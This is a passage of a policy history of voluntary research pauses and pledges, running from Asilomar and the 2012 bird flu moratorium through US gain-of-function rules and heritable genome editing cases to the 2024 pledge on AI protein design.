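While the biologists were waiting, the Soviet government expanded a secret biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and used it to bring modern genetics into weapons research. Western governments learned much of what they know about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. Both described efforts to make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which is also the aim of some experiments of the first type described in the Berg letter.

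The Soviet programme was the hardest kind of non-signatory for a pledge to influence. Its managers didn't need journals, foreign grants or the good opinion of colleagues abroad, and they were trying to produce the harm that the signers wanted to avoid. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but this could not reveal or restrain secret institutes at home. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, a month after the meeting, did not stop the programme either.

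The moratorium was still worth having, even though it could not stop one determined state. Berg's committee was worried about accidents in ordinary laboratories. Each laboratory doing the experiments added to that risk, and the pause reached nearly all of them.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept weapons off the agenda. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that people at the time regarded the subject as largely settled because countries had recently signed the weapons convention. The defectors later showed that they were wrong. But a group of molecular biologists could hardly have discovered Biopreparat, and a long argument about weapons might have prevented their agreement on laboratory safety.

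Critics also object that scientists made decisions about risks to everyone with almost no outsiders taking part. Berg estimated that about 15% of the participants came from the media, but these reporters could only tell the public what the scientists had decided. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's wider significance as still controversial. The public soon gained a say through local government. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, asked for a local pause on the riskier experiments and appointed a board of citizens to study them. In 1977 the city passed an ordinance that covered private laboratories as well as those with federal grants. Many scientists had feared that public debate would hold the field back, but Berg came to think that it had encouraged responsible discussion.

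In February 2025 researchers returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. Over the next three months they wrote and endorsed 27 short texts, called entreaties, rather than trying to agree on a single statement. One condemns the development, stockpiling and use of biological weapons. Yousif Shamoo, a biologist at Rice University, argued that breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975 had made a new condemnation necessary. Each text needed endorsement from only 10% of those attending, so its acceptance does not mean that most of them agreed with it. Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise the meeting, later presented its work at a workshop with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen. However, the entreaties are only recommendations, which no researcher in China or elsewhere has to follow.

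### The bird flu pause of 2012

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his group had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans but often kills those it does infect. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a hybrid flu virus. Both hoped to learn which natural changes in flu viruses might start a pandemic, but critics feared that a lab-made virus could escape and start one.

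On 20 January 2012, *Science* and *Nature* published *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012), a letter in which 39 signatories promised to stop some bird flu research for 60 days. The pause covered research "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals" (quoted in Bio-IT World, *Flu Researchers Voluntarily Pause*, 2012). It applied only to highly pathogenic H5N1, not to other bird flu viruses. The signers came from around the world (Asian Scientist, *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days*, 2012). They included Hualan Chen, who led China's best-known group in the field, and researchers at American government laboratories as well as universities.

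That list left out few groups that could do the work. The experiments required a high-containment laboratory, suitable animals and years of experience with flu viruses, and the scientists who had all three mostly knew one another. They also relied on governments for permits and money, and many governments were already reconsidering what they would allow.

The bird flu pause came later in the research than Berg's. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already done their experiments, so the signers could only hold back the next ones. Grady reported in January that the two journals planned to leave out important details of the finished work. An American advisory board then changed its advice, and the journals printed both papers in full in May and June, during the pause. This was the reverse of the fission secrecy, because a laboratory that had not signed could read the results and continue from there while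 the signers waited.

The 60 days were due to end on 20 March. The signers extended the pause so that governments could review safety and security, but the reviews reached different conclusions. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, reported that the Dutch government's advisers still accepted a strengthened level 3, the second-highest containment level. The Public Health Agency of Canada required level 4, the highest. The three virologists argued in October that anyone with approval from their government and institution should now resume, because studying transmission was essential for preparing for a pandemic. By then the signers had waited several times longer than they had promised, and only some of them had permission to resume.

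In January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared the moratorium over after just over a year. Their statement, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, explained that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) reported that experiments could resume within weeks. According to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*, researchers in the Netherlands, Canada, China and elsewhere could return to work, but laboratories in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, had to wait for a decision from the US government.

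The end of the pause shows that scientists can agree to halt research more easily than their governments can agree on the conditions for resuming it. Once the signers gave up on a common restart date, each laboratory followed its own national rules, and the work resumed when the first countries approved it. The American funding condition held back some groups, including some outside the United States, for longer than the pledge did.

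Work soon resumed in all three leading countries. Fouchier's group kept studying how H5N1 could become airborne and published further results in 2014. In China, Chen's group published a study in May 2013 on hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus, some of which spread between guinea pigs. American officials issued rules in February 2013 for deciding which H5N1 projects to fund, and laboratories that met them could continue. That August, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other researchers announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, a different bird flu virus that had begun to infect people in China. The year's delay gave governments time to write rules, but the main groups did not abandon the research.

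### American funding rules since 2014

The next pause came from a funder, the American government. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, it stopped giving new money to some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. The government also asked scientists who already had funding, from any source, to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such proposals. During the pause, laboratories in Europe or Asia with their own funding did not need the American government's permission to do these experiments.

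President Trump introduced a stricter approach by executive order on 5 May 2025. The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* records that two days later the NIH stopped accepting new applications for research it classed as dangerous. In June, the NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced how the agency would treat existing projects. The University of Maine told its researchers that the NIH would end support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else.

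A permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026. United States Government (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment, where the result could seriously damage society. The policy applies to any agent, whereas earlier policies relied on lists of agents. However, its rules depend on who funds the work and where it takes place.

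| Research | What the July 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research with federal money | Banned |
| Federally funded research that might lead to one of the seven outcomes | Allowed only after an independent board has reviewed it |
| Federally funded work in a country of concern, or with a listed institution or person abroad | Banned |
| Other federally funded work abroad | Allowed after an assessment of the risk and the local oversight |
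| Privately funded work at an institution that also receives federal life-science money | The institution must look for risky projects and report them every year; the government urges it to stop the dangerous ones |
| Work at an American institution without federal money | The government encourages equivalent precautions, and an institution that refuses may find it harder to get federal money later |
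| Purely computational research | Not banned, unless it involves a listed country, institution or person |
| Work abroad without American money | The government encourages a worldwide halt |

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal grants and, for up to five years, access to federal life-science funding. This is a serious penalty for a university that depends on the NIH, and the duty to report extends it to privately funded work on the same campus. It is a much weaker penalty for a company that does not seek federal grants. According to the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law. Existing laws on dangerous pathogens and exports still apply, but they do not amount to a general ban.

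The rule on countries of concern may reduce American influence in one respect. In January 2013, some foreign laboratories had to wait because they were using American money. A laboratory that can no longer receive American money has no American grant to lose, so only its own government and funders can set conditions.

Critics of the new policy include people who want strict oversight. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some of them find the wording too vague to show which projects the government will fund. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, sees the policy as an attempt to discourage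 infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects that the government stopped in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which gives the critics a good argument. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so these projects look very different from the flu experiments that started the controversy.

Those projects remain on hold under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) until the agency has issued its own guidance and the review board exists. The policy sets a deadline of 17 November 2026 for guidance to institutions, although another passage gives agencies until mid-January 2027. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described the work as paused and recorded no such guidance from NIH.

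## Heritable human genome editing since 2015

Editing the genes of a human embryo takes far less equipment and experience than the bird flu experiments did, so it is a harder test of scientists' pledges. Changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm is called germline editing, and the change is heritable because the resulting child can pass it on. Somatic editing treats a patient's other cells, such as blood or liver cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

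CRISPR, a tool that biologists adapted from bacteria in 2012, cuts a chosen stretch of DNA in a living cell, and the gene changes when the cell repairs the cut. CRISPR made editing so much more accurate and efficient that biomedical laboratories were using it widely within three years.

### The 2015 summit statement

In 2015 the Chinese researcher Junjiu Huang caused a dispute by using CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the American national academies, the Royal Society in London and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit on gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter in 1974, chaired the 12-member organising committee, which also included Paul Berg and two scientists from Chinese institutes.

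The committee's closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. Regulators would also have to oversee any such use. The statement added that no proposed use yet met these criteria, and that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

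In 2015 the committee's conditions clearly ruled out heritable genome editing, but the committee did not say who would decide when they had been met. It set no date, created no body to which a researcher could apply, and recognised that each nation had authority over its own scientists. A researcher who believed in his own method could therefore decide for himself that he had met the conditions.

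According to Cohen's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019), an investigation for the journal *Science*, a February 2017 report by the American academies concluded that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. The report described these criteria as "necessarily vague" and did not call for an international ban. When the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui was later asked whether he understood the principles in this report and a similar British one, he answered, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

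### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and had trained at Rice and Stanford in the United States. In January 2017 he told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethics approval to create gene-edited babies. In June 2017, 18 months after the summit statement, he held his first consent meeting with volunteers.

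He recruited eight couples in which the husband had HIV. He wanted to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to infect cells, so that the children would resist the virus. The medical case was weak. A standard fertility procedure already keeps fathers from infecting embryos by removing the virus from sperm, and the children could avoid HIV later in life by ordinary means.

One woman was pregnant by April 2018 and gave birth to twin girls that autumn. He Jiankui planned to announce the births alongside a published paper, but a reporter for MIT Technology Review found his entry in a Chinese trial registry. The story came out on 26 November, just before a second international summit in Hong Kong. According to AP's *Gene-edited babies in China*, the agency then released its own interview, in which he said, "Society will decide what to do next". Two days later he presented his data at the summit.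 He said one twin had the edit in only one of her two copies of the gene and would not be protected. He also revealed a second pregnancy, which led to the birth of a third child in 2019.

CRISPR was the easy part of He Jiankui's experiment, but he also needed embryologists, a fertility clinic, willing couples and an ethics committee's signature. Lacking any one of these might have stopped him. The hospital named on the approval form later denied taking part and said that the signatures looked forged. Fertility clinics could in principle block such experiments by refusing to take part, but there are a great many clinics in many countries, and a researcher needs only one to agree.

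### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing before the experiment became public. Cohen describes very different reactions among them. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, warned him that he was risking the child's health, but also wrote, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford, advised against the project, then urged him to get proper approval, and congratulated him on the pregnancy. Matthew Porteus, another Stanford scientist, spent over half an hour telling He Jiankui why the project was wrong and believed he had talked him out of it. Stanford later reviewed the conduct of Quake, Porteus and a bioethicist, William Hurlbut, and cleared all three.

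None of He Jiankui's confidants told the public. *Making sense of it all*, an ethical analysis of the case, argues that earlier disclosure might have prevented the first pregnancy, and that disclosure after the twins were born might still have prevented the second. Some confidants learned of the project too late to prevent the first. But if each of sixty people had an independent 5% chance of going public, the chance that at least one would do so would have been 95%. Their silence suggests that the same things held them all back. He Jiankui had asked for confidentiality, many of them had no authority over him, and the 2015 statement did not specify where to report a breach. *Nature* did not propose a way for scientists to flag dangerous research until March 2019.

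Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William's son, puts more of the blame on scientific leaders, who he thinks failed to set a clear enough limit. He also thinks the 2017 report helped to produce the experiment. Richard Hynes, who worked on the report, replied that nothing in it gave He Jiankui permission. Hynes is right, since the experiment broke several of the report's criteria, but Hurlbut has a point that the report had an effect, because its conditions were vague enough for an ambitious researcher to claim he had met them. A flat prohibition would have removed that excuse, though it might not have stopped him. A Chinese court later found that he had forged ethics approvals, which makes it hard to believe he sincerely thought he had permission.

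### Condemnation and prison

Within a day of the news, 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning He Jiankui's work. On 29 November, China's government ordered his team to stop, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). He lost his university post and the leadership of a company he had founded.

The summit's organisers called the experiment irresponsible and listed its flaws, including its weak medical justification and secrecy. But the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) also said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. The committee was trying to set standards for a technology its members expected to improve. The message was confusing, though, because it came days after somebody had broken the previous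 guidance.

On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). Two embryologists who worked with him received sentences of two years and 18 months. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies* adds that he is barred for life from working in reproductive medicine. *Human genome editing*, an article on preventing rogue experiments, reports that all three men pleaded guilty.

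The charge was practising medicine illegally, because Chinese law had no offence that fit better. Scientific American's *Russian Biologist Plans More CRISPR-Edited Babies* notes that China's health ministry had banned the genetic modification of embryos for reproduction in 2003 without attaching penalties. The trial was closed to the public, and some Chinese observers thought the court had stretched the law. Still, a state had now punished a man for conduct that the 2015 committee had called irresponsible but had no power to punish.

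### The 2019 call for a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using germline editing to make children. According to Cohen's *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (2019), they included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR, as well as Berg, Eric Lander of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts and Wei Wensheng of Peking University. The head of the US National Institutes of Health endorsed their call.

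They were asking governments, and not only scientists, to make the promise. Each country would pledge not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country that wanted to permit a particular use would have to:

- give public notice
- take part in an open international assessment of whether the use was justified
- make sure that it had broad support among its own people

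The moratorium would allow laboratory research on embryos as long as nobody transferred one to a womb, and it would not cover somatic editing. The signatories wanted an international body, possibly under the World Health Organization (WHO), to coordinate discussion. According to New Atlas, countries that refused to commit or broke their word could also be flagged. Lander admitted there was no legal way to punish them. "You can enforce by international opprobrium," he said.

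Many leading scientists declined to sign, although they also opposed clinical use at that time. Baltimore saw no need for a moratorium and complained that the call turned the issue into "one of semantics". In BioSpace's *Leading Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Specific Types of CRISPR Editing*, George Daley, dean of Harvard Medical School, asked how long a moratorium would last, who could end it, and whether it would encourage legislators to ban more than the signatories intended. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist in London, worried about research funding. Jin-Soo Kim, a South Korean gene-editing researcher, thought that properly investigating and punishing He Jiankui would deter others more effectively.

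Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory had helped to invent the CRISPR tool, called for a moratorium in 2015, but by 2019 she thought the time for one had passed. She told reporters that she wanted strict regulation, and that a moratorium was "of indefinite length" and offered no route to responsible use. That objection does not fit the actual proposal well, since it suggested a term and laid out such a route. Her stronger argument, reported in Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes*, was that He Jiankui had apparently not expected to lose his funding, his laboratory and his ability to publish, and that future offenders should know in advance that they would face these losses.

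George Church, a Harvard geneticist, said that laws in the United States, China and elsewhere already restricted the work more than the voluntary system would. Fortune (2019) reported that around 30 countries had direct or indirect bans. A pledge would add little in those countries. It would matter most in countries with no clear law, but a promise backed only by disapproval would also be weakest there. Sixty-two scientists, ethicists and biotechnology executives seem to have wanted more than a voluntary pledge. In April they asked the American health secretary to work for a *binding* global moratorium, according to ASGCT's *Scientific Leaders Call For Global Moratorium on Germline Gene Editing* (2019).

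### Denis Rebrikov's plan in Russia

In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a geneticist at a large state fertility centre in Moscow, announced that he wanted to produce gene-edited babies. Asked about international efforts to ban such work, he said, "We can't stop progress with words on paper" (Cohen, *Russian geneticist answers challenges to his plan to make gene-edited babies*, 2019). Russia restricted genetic engineering in general, but its rules on assisted reproduction did not mention gene editing, and it was unclear how the authorities would treat an edited embryo.

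Rebrikov first planned to edit CCR5, as He Jiankui had done. He later turned to GJB2, a gene in which some mutations cause deafness. If both parents are deaf because of the same mutations, all their children will be deaf too, so they cannot choose an unaffected embryo. This gave him a better medical argument, although deafness is not life-threatening and hearing implants exist.

Opposition came from inside Russia as well as abroad. In September 2019 the health ministry's chief specialist in medical genetics said that Russian geneticists were preparing to ask the minister to freeze genome-editing experiments (TASS, 2019). The next month Rebrikov faced his critics at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, as Cohen's *Embattled Russian scientist sharpens plans to create gene-edited babies* (2019) describes. By then he had begun editing donated eggs, but only in the laboratory.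 Scientific American's *Russian “CRISPR Baby” Scientist Has Started Editing Genes in Human Eggs* quotes his promise that he would "definitely not transfer an edited embryo without the permission of the regulator".

The permission did not come, and in October the health ministry called any clinical use of embryo editing premature. The ministry also backed the WHO's position against such use, according to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group. The WHO's director-general had asked all countries not to permit the work, and RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that the WHO's expert committee welcomed Russia's answer. The couple closest to taking part had also stepped back, at least temporarily. Nobody has publicly reported a birth from the project.

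Rebrikov dismissed international declarations, but he deferred to his own government. The ministry with the power to refuse him cited one of those declarations when it did, so the norm restrained him indirectly. This restraint might have failed if he had been willing to work in secret, as He Jiankui was.

### Restraints inside China

*Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) differs from the many accounts of the He Jiankui case that treat China as a place outside Western scientific norms. Joy Zhang and her two co-authors took part in some of the events, so they aren't neutral, but their account is detailed.

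In 2003, the Chinese government reacted to foreign criticism of experiments with human-rabbit embryos by hastily banning work it had earlier approved. Many Chinese scientists concluded that they needed clear rules to protect themselves. When Huang's embryo editing caused an outcry in 2015, some people urged the authorities to denounce him. The bioethicist Xiaomei Zhai and others pointed out that he had broken no Chinese or international rule, and the ministries supported him. The same reasoning explains the anger of the 122 scientists in 2018, since rules could protect researchers who followed them only if anyone who broke them faced consequences.

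Chinese academics then pushed for laws to replace the ineffective 2003 ban. When the government published a 32-page draft regulation on genetic research, scholars from 16 institutions sent back 40 pages of suggestions, some of which officials adopted. China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect the law, health and ethics. In March 2021, an amendment to the Criminal Law made implanting a gene-edited human embryo a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. Ethics guidelines from 2024 rule out clinical research on germline editing for now.

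Scholars wanted ethical oversight to cover industry and other privately funded research, but Zhang and her co-authors report that the government ignored this advice when it revised its review rules in February 2023. American limits on dangerous biology have a similar weakness because they apply mostly to federally funded research.

Chinese scientists also tried to shape norms beyond their own country. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 are ten principles for scientists and their institutions on preventing the misuse of biology. They grew out of a proposal that China and Pakistan made to members of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016. *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021) describes how Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 scientific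 academies, drafted the text. The Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department both supported the work. More than 20 scientists from 16 countries discussed the text, and the partnership endorsed it in July 2021.

The guidelines are voluntary and include no call to stop particular experiments, so they could not have prevented the embryo editing. They matter here because the proposal began in China and American institutions joined it, whereas people usually picture a Western pledge that needs Chinese signatures.

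He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and soon began advertising a new gene therapy for a muscle disease in which he had no expertise. In February 2023 a forum run by Chinese and foreign academics invited him to an online discussion. About 110 people attended, at least 70 of them Chinese academics, but he refused to answer their questions. Within 36 hours he stopped marketing the therapy to patients online.

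On 5 March 2023, the day before the third international summit began in London, Chinese bioethicists, lawyers and scientists published a consensus statement. It condemned He Jiankui's new venture, asked the authorities to supervise such work properly, and protested against the secrecy and censorship around his trial. Publishing it took courage because the government is especially intolerant of dissent during the annual National People's Congress, which opened that morning.

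Peer pressure exists in China, but it depends on people being allowed to criticise in public, which censorship limits. After the February discussion, officials pressured one of its organisers and told several participants to delete their posts about it. Chinese universities had earlier refused to host a debate with He Jiankui, which made it easier for him to promote himself unchallenged.

### The ten-year call and the American companies

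In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a new moratorium, this time for ten years. The Alliance has more than 400 member organisations in 25 countries. Its *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives the three groups' reasons as unsolved safety problems, no compelling medical need and no ethical agreement.

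Drawing on lessons from 2018, the societies want not only stronger laws but also to deny money and academic rewards to anyone who does unapproved work, and to restrict access to the necessary equipment and materials. Restricting access will be difficult because laboratories use the same CRISPR materials for somatic research and clinics need the same equipment for ordinary fertility treatment. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out. Its supporters also give up little by backing it, since their members mostly develop somatic therapies, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business.

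Private companies were now the most likely to go ahead. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, whose interest in embryo editing became public in 2025. Before co-founding Preventive, Lucas Harrington estimated that the editing might cost only a few thousand dollars per embryo. Proving it safe would cost far more. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article summarising American and British press reports, puts Preventive's funding at $30 million, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase among the backers. It also reports that the company has considered early research in a country with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Harrington says that Preventive has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its safety results before it considers a trial.

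In November 2025 the three societies responded to news of such plans by repeating their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). The companies carried on. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, but one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics, in New York. In August, Smith and Hunt again argued for waiting at least ten years, in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026).

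A reporter who visited Origin for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) found the company testing gene editors on cells from donated embryos. Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, so no American company can lawfully use them to start a pregnancy in the United States. Tie hopes to persuade Congress to lift the ban. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who helped organise the 2018 summit, worries about "genome-editing tourism" to countries with weaker rules. In 2017 He Jiankui was already looking for investors in a medical tourism company that might operate in China or Thailand.

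### Whether the norm failed or held

On one reading, the norm failed completely. It relied on trust, and although about sixty people knew or suspected that a scientist was breaking it, three children with edited genomes were still born. The first pregnancy began less than two and a half years after the summit statement. The scientist was later imprisoned, but that could not undo the edits.

Another reading is that one man broke the norm and almost everyone else kept it. Nobody has publicly reported another gene-edited baby since 2019, although the tools have improved. In the radio report *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asks whether AI leaders could follow the field's example.

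The second reading is closer to the truth, but it overstates the norm's effect. Laws, the threat of prison and the risk of harming a child also discouraged imitators. Demand is small too, since most couples with an inherited disease can have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The lack of reported births is also weaker evidence that none have occurred than it was before 2018, because He Jiankui expected fame, whereas anyone who repeats his experiment now has good reason to hide it.

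The danger of heritable editing also grows mostly with the number of edited births. A mistake may harm an edited child and that child's descendants, but not everyone alive, so a norm that keeps the number of births at three instead of three hundred prevents much of the harm even though somebody broke it.

We cannot know how many years the scientists' statements alone gained. They probably had the most effect where a government could act on them, as in Russia. The new companies differ from a lone researcher because their investors will profit from edited babies only if some country eventually allows them. Origin has chosen to lobby Congress, which suggests that American law still constrains it, but a single government elsewhere could give a company the permission that Rebrikov never got.

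## The 2024 protein design pledge and the biological AI models released since

Unlike He Jiankui, who needed a fertility clinic and willing couples to edit embryos, someone designing a protein needs only a computer until they want to make it. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Biological AI models, trained on protein, DNA or other biological data, can predict the shape of a chain or generate new chains that should do a given job. Researchers use these models to look for medicines, vaccines and enzymes, but they might also help somebody design a harmful molecule. In 2024 many of the people who build these models signed a pledge about how they would develop and share them.

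### The Seattle meeting

The pledge grew out of a meeting that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design organised in Seattle on 25 October 2023. According to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, academics from around the world attended, along with people from companies, charitable funders and the White House science office. Afterwards the institute promised to help write voluntary guidelines for the whole field.

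Ian Haydon, who ran the institute's communications and helped prepare the text, told GeekWire (2024) that the 1975 Asilomar conference was "our explicit model". The biologists at Asilomar ended a moratorium but still ruled out certain experiments. The protein designers had not paused any research, and their pledge covers how signatories should work without naming any experiment or model they must avoid.

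### The ten commitments

The organisers presented the text at a conference in Boston on 8 March 2024, under the title *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). It contains ten commitments. Keeping some of them would leave evidence that an outsider could look for, but others are so general that almost any conduct would satisfy them.

| Commitment | What an outsider could check |
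|---|---|
| 1. Do research that benefits society, and avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | Very little, since each signatory decides what is harmful |
| 2. Support the response to disease outbreaks and other emergencies | Very little, since any contribution counts |
| 3. Buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | Purchase records |
| 4. Support better screening of DNA orders | Very little |
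| 5. Keep evaluating one's own software, and reduce all meaningful risks | Published evaluations, and whether the developer limited access |
| 6. Support better ways of evaluating the software | Very little |
| 7. Review the field's abilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Whether the meetings take place |
| 8. Report concerning research practices | Very little, since reports are usually confidential |
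| 9. Communicate the benefits and risks of one's research | Statements in papers and alongside software |
| 10. Revise the commitments when necessary and share them with newcomers | Dated revisions of the text |

Only the promise about buying DNA is precise enough to make a breach obvious, and an outsider would still need to see a laboratory's invoices to detect one. The fifth commitment matters most for the release of models. The suggested ways of keeping it include testing a model before release, fixing any meaningful risk, and limiting the release if the developer cannot fix it. But the developer tests the model and decides which risks are meaningful. The 2015 statement on germline editing had the same weakness. The protein designers explicitly allowed this discretion by asking signatories to carry out the commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them".

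The eighth commitment, to report concerning work, might have helped in the case of He Jiankui, whose confidants all kept quiet. People may find it harder to stay silent once they have promised to report. However, the text doesn't name the "appropriate authorities", so a worried colleague would still have to work out whom to tell.

Signatories have kept at least part of the seventh commitment. In January 2025, experts in biomolecular design and biosecurity policy held a workshop that built on the pledge, and the report *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* gives their recommendations to scientists, officials and funders. There is less evidence that signatories have kept the tenth commitment. The official copy from April 2025 listed more names but was still dated March 2024.

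### Who signed

More than 90 researchers had signed the pledge when Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported its launch, and the total passed 100 almost immediately. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* described the signatories as senior scientists from more than 20 countries. About a week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* reported 154 scientists from 28 countries. That figure probably includes non-signatories, because Rosetta Commons counted two people from the organisers' separate list of supporters, which anyone could join: the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the former White House official Raj Panjabi.

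The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* reports that over 170 research team leaders signed the pledge in 2024. By 24 April 2025 the official list had 186 names from 23 countries, fewer countries than Rosetta Commons had reported a year earlier.

Of the 186 people on the list, 105 worked at least partly in the United States. Sixteen worked in Britain, nine in Germany, seven each in France and Canada, and six in China. These figures count people with posts in two countries once for each country. Of the six in China, two worked at Westlake University and one each at Peking University, ShanghaiTech University, Hubei University of Technology and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences. Nobody on the list worked in India or Russia.

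The signatories include many of the field's best-known researchers, such as David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design and won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and Frances Arnold, an earlier laureate. Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold, the most famous model for predicting protein shapes. None of the company's researchers were among the first signatories, but two had joined by April 2025. They signed as individuals, and the organisers stressed that a signature did not commit the signatory's employer. A company can therefore release a model on terms that its own scientists have promised to avoid.

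### Why the signatories favoured openness

GeekWire reported that the organisers did not intend to enforce the commitments. When its reporter asked whether the pledge would have any effect, Haydon replied that "implementation is the next and most important step" and that he expected scientists to work closely with funders, publishers and policymakers. Any of those three groups could penalise scientists who broke the commitments, which the pledge did not do. A journal, for instance, could refuse papers from laboratories that had not tested their models, and the pledge suggests that journals might require authors to have bought DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

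Releasing models openly was part of the pledge. The signatories wrote that open-source software had helped their field advance quickly and let many laboratories take part. They believed that the benefits of sharing scientific methods "strongly outweigh potential risks", and warned against using exaggerated risks as an excuse to limit open science. In their view, developers should restrict access only when they find a meaningful risk they cannot resolve.

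The signatories were confident mainly because a designed protein cannot hurt anybody until somebody makes it, which usually means ordering DNA from a supplier who can refuse. Releasing the design software openly adds little risk if suppliers reliably catch dangerous orders, but if they don't, it may put a dangerous design within reach of people whom nobody has checked. The case for openness therefore depends on screening that most of the signatories do not control.

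### The reply in *Science*

In *AI and biosecurity*, an August 2024 article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues called developers' voluntary commitments "meaningful and important" but argued that they "cannot stand alone". Two of the ten authors had signed the protein design pledge as supporters, and three had worked on Evo, one of the leading biological models.

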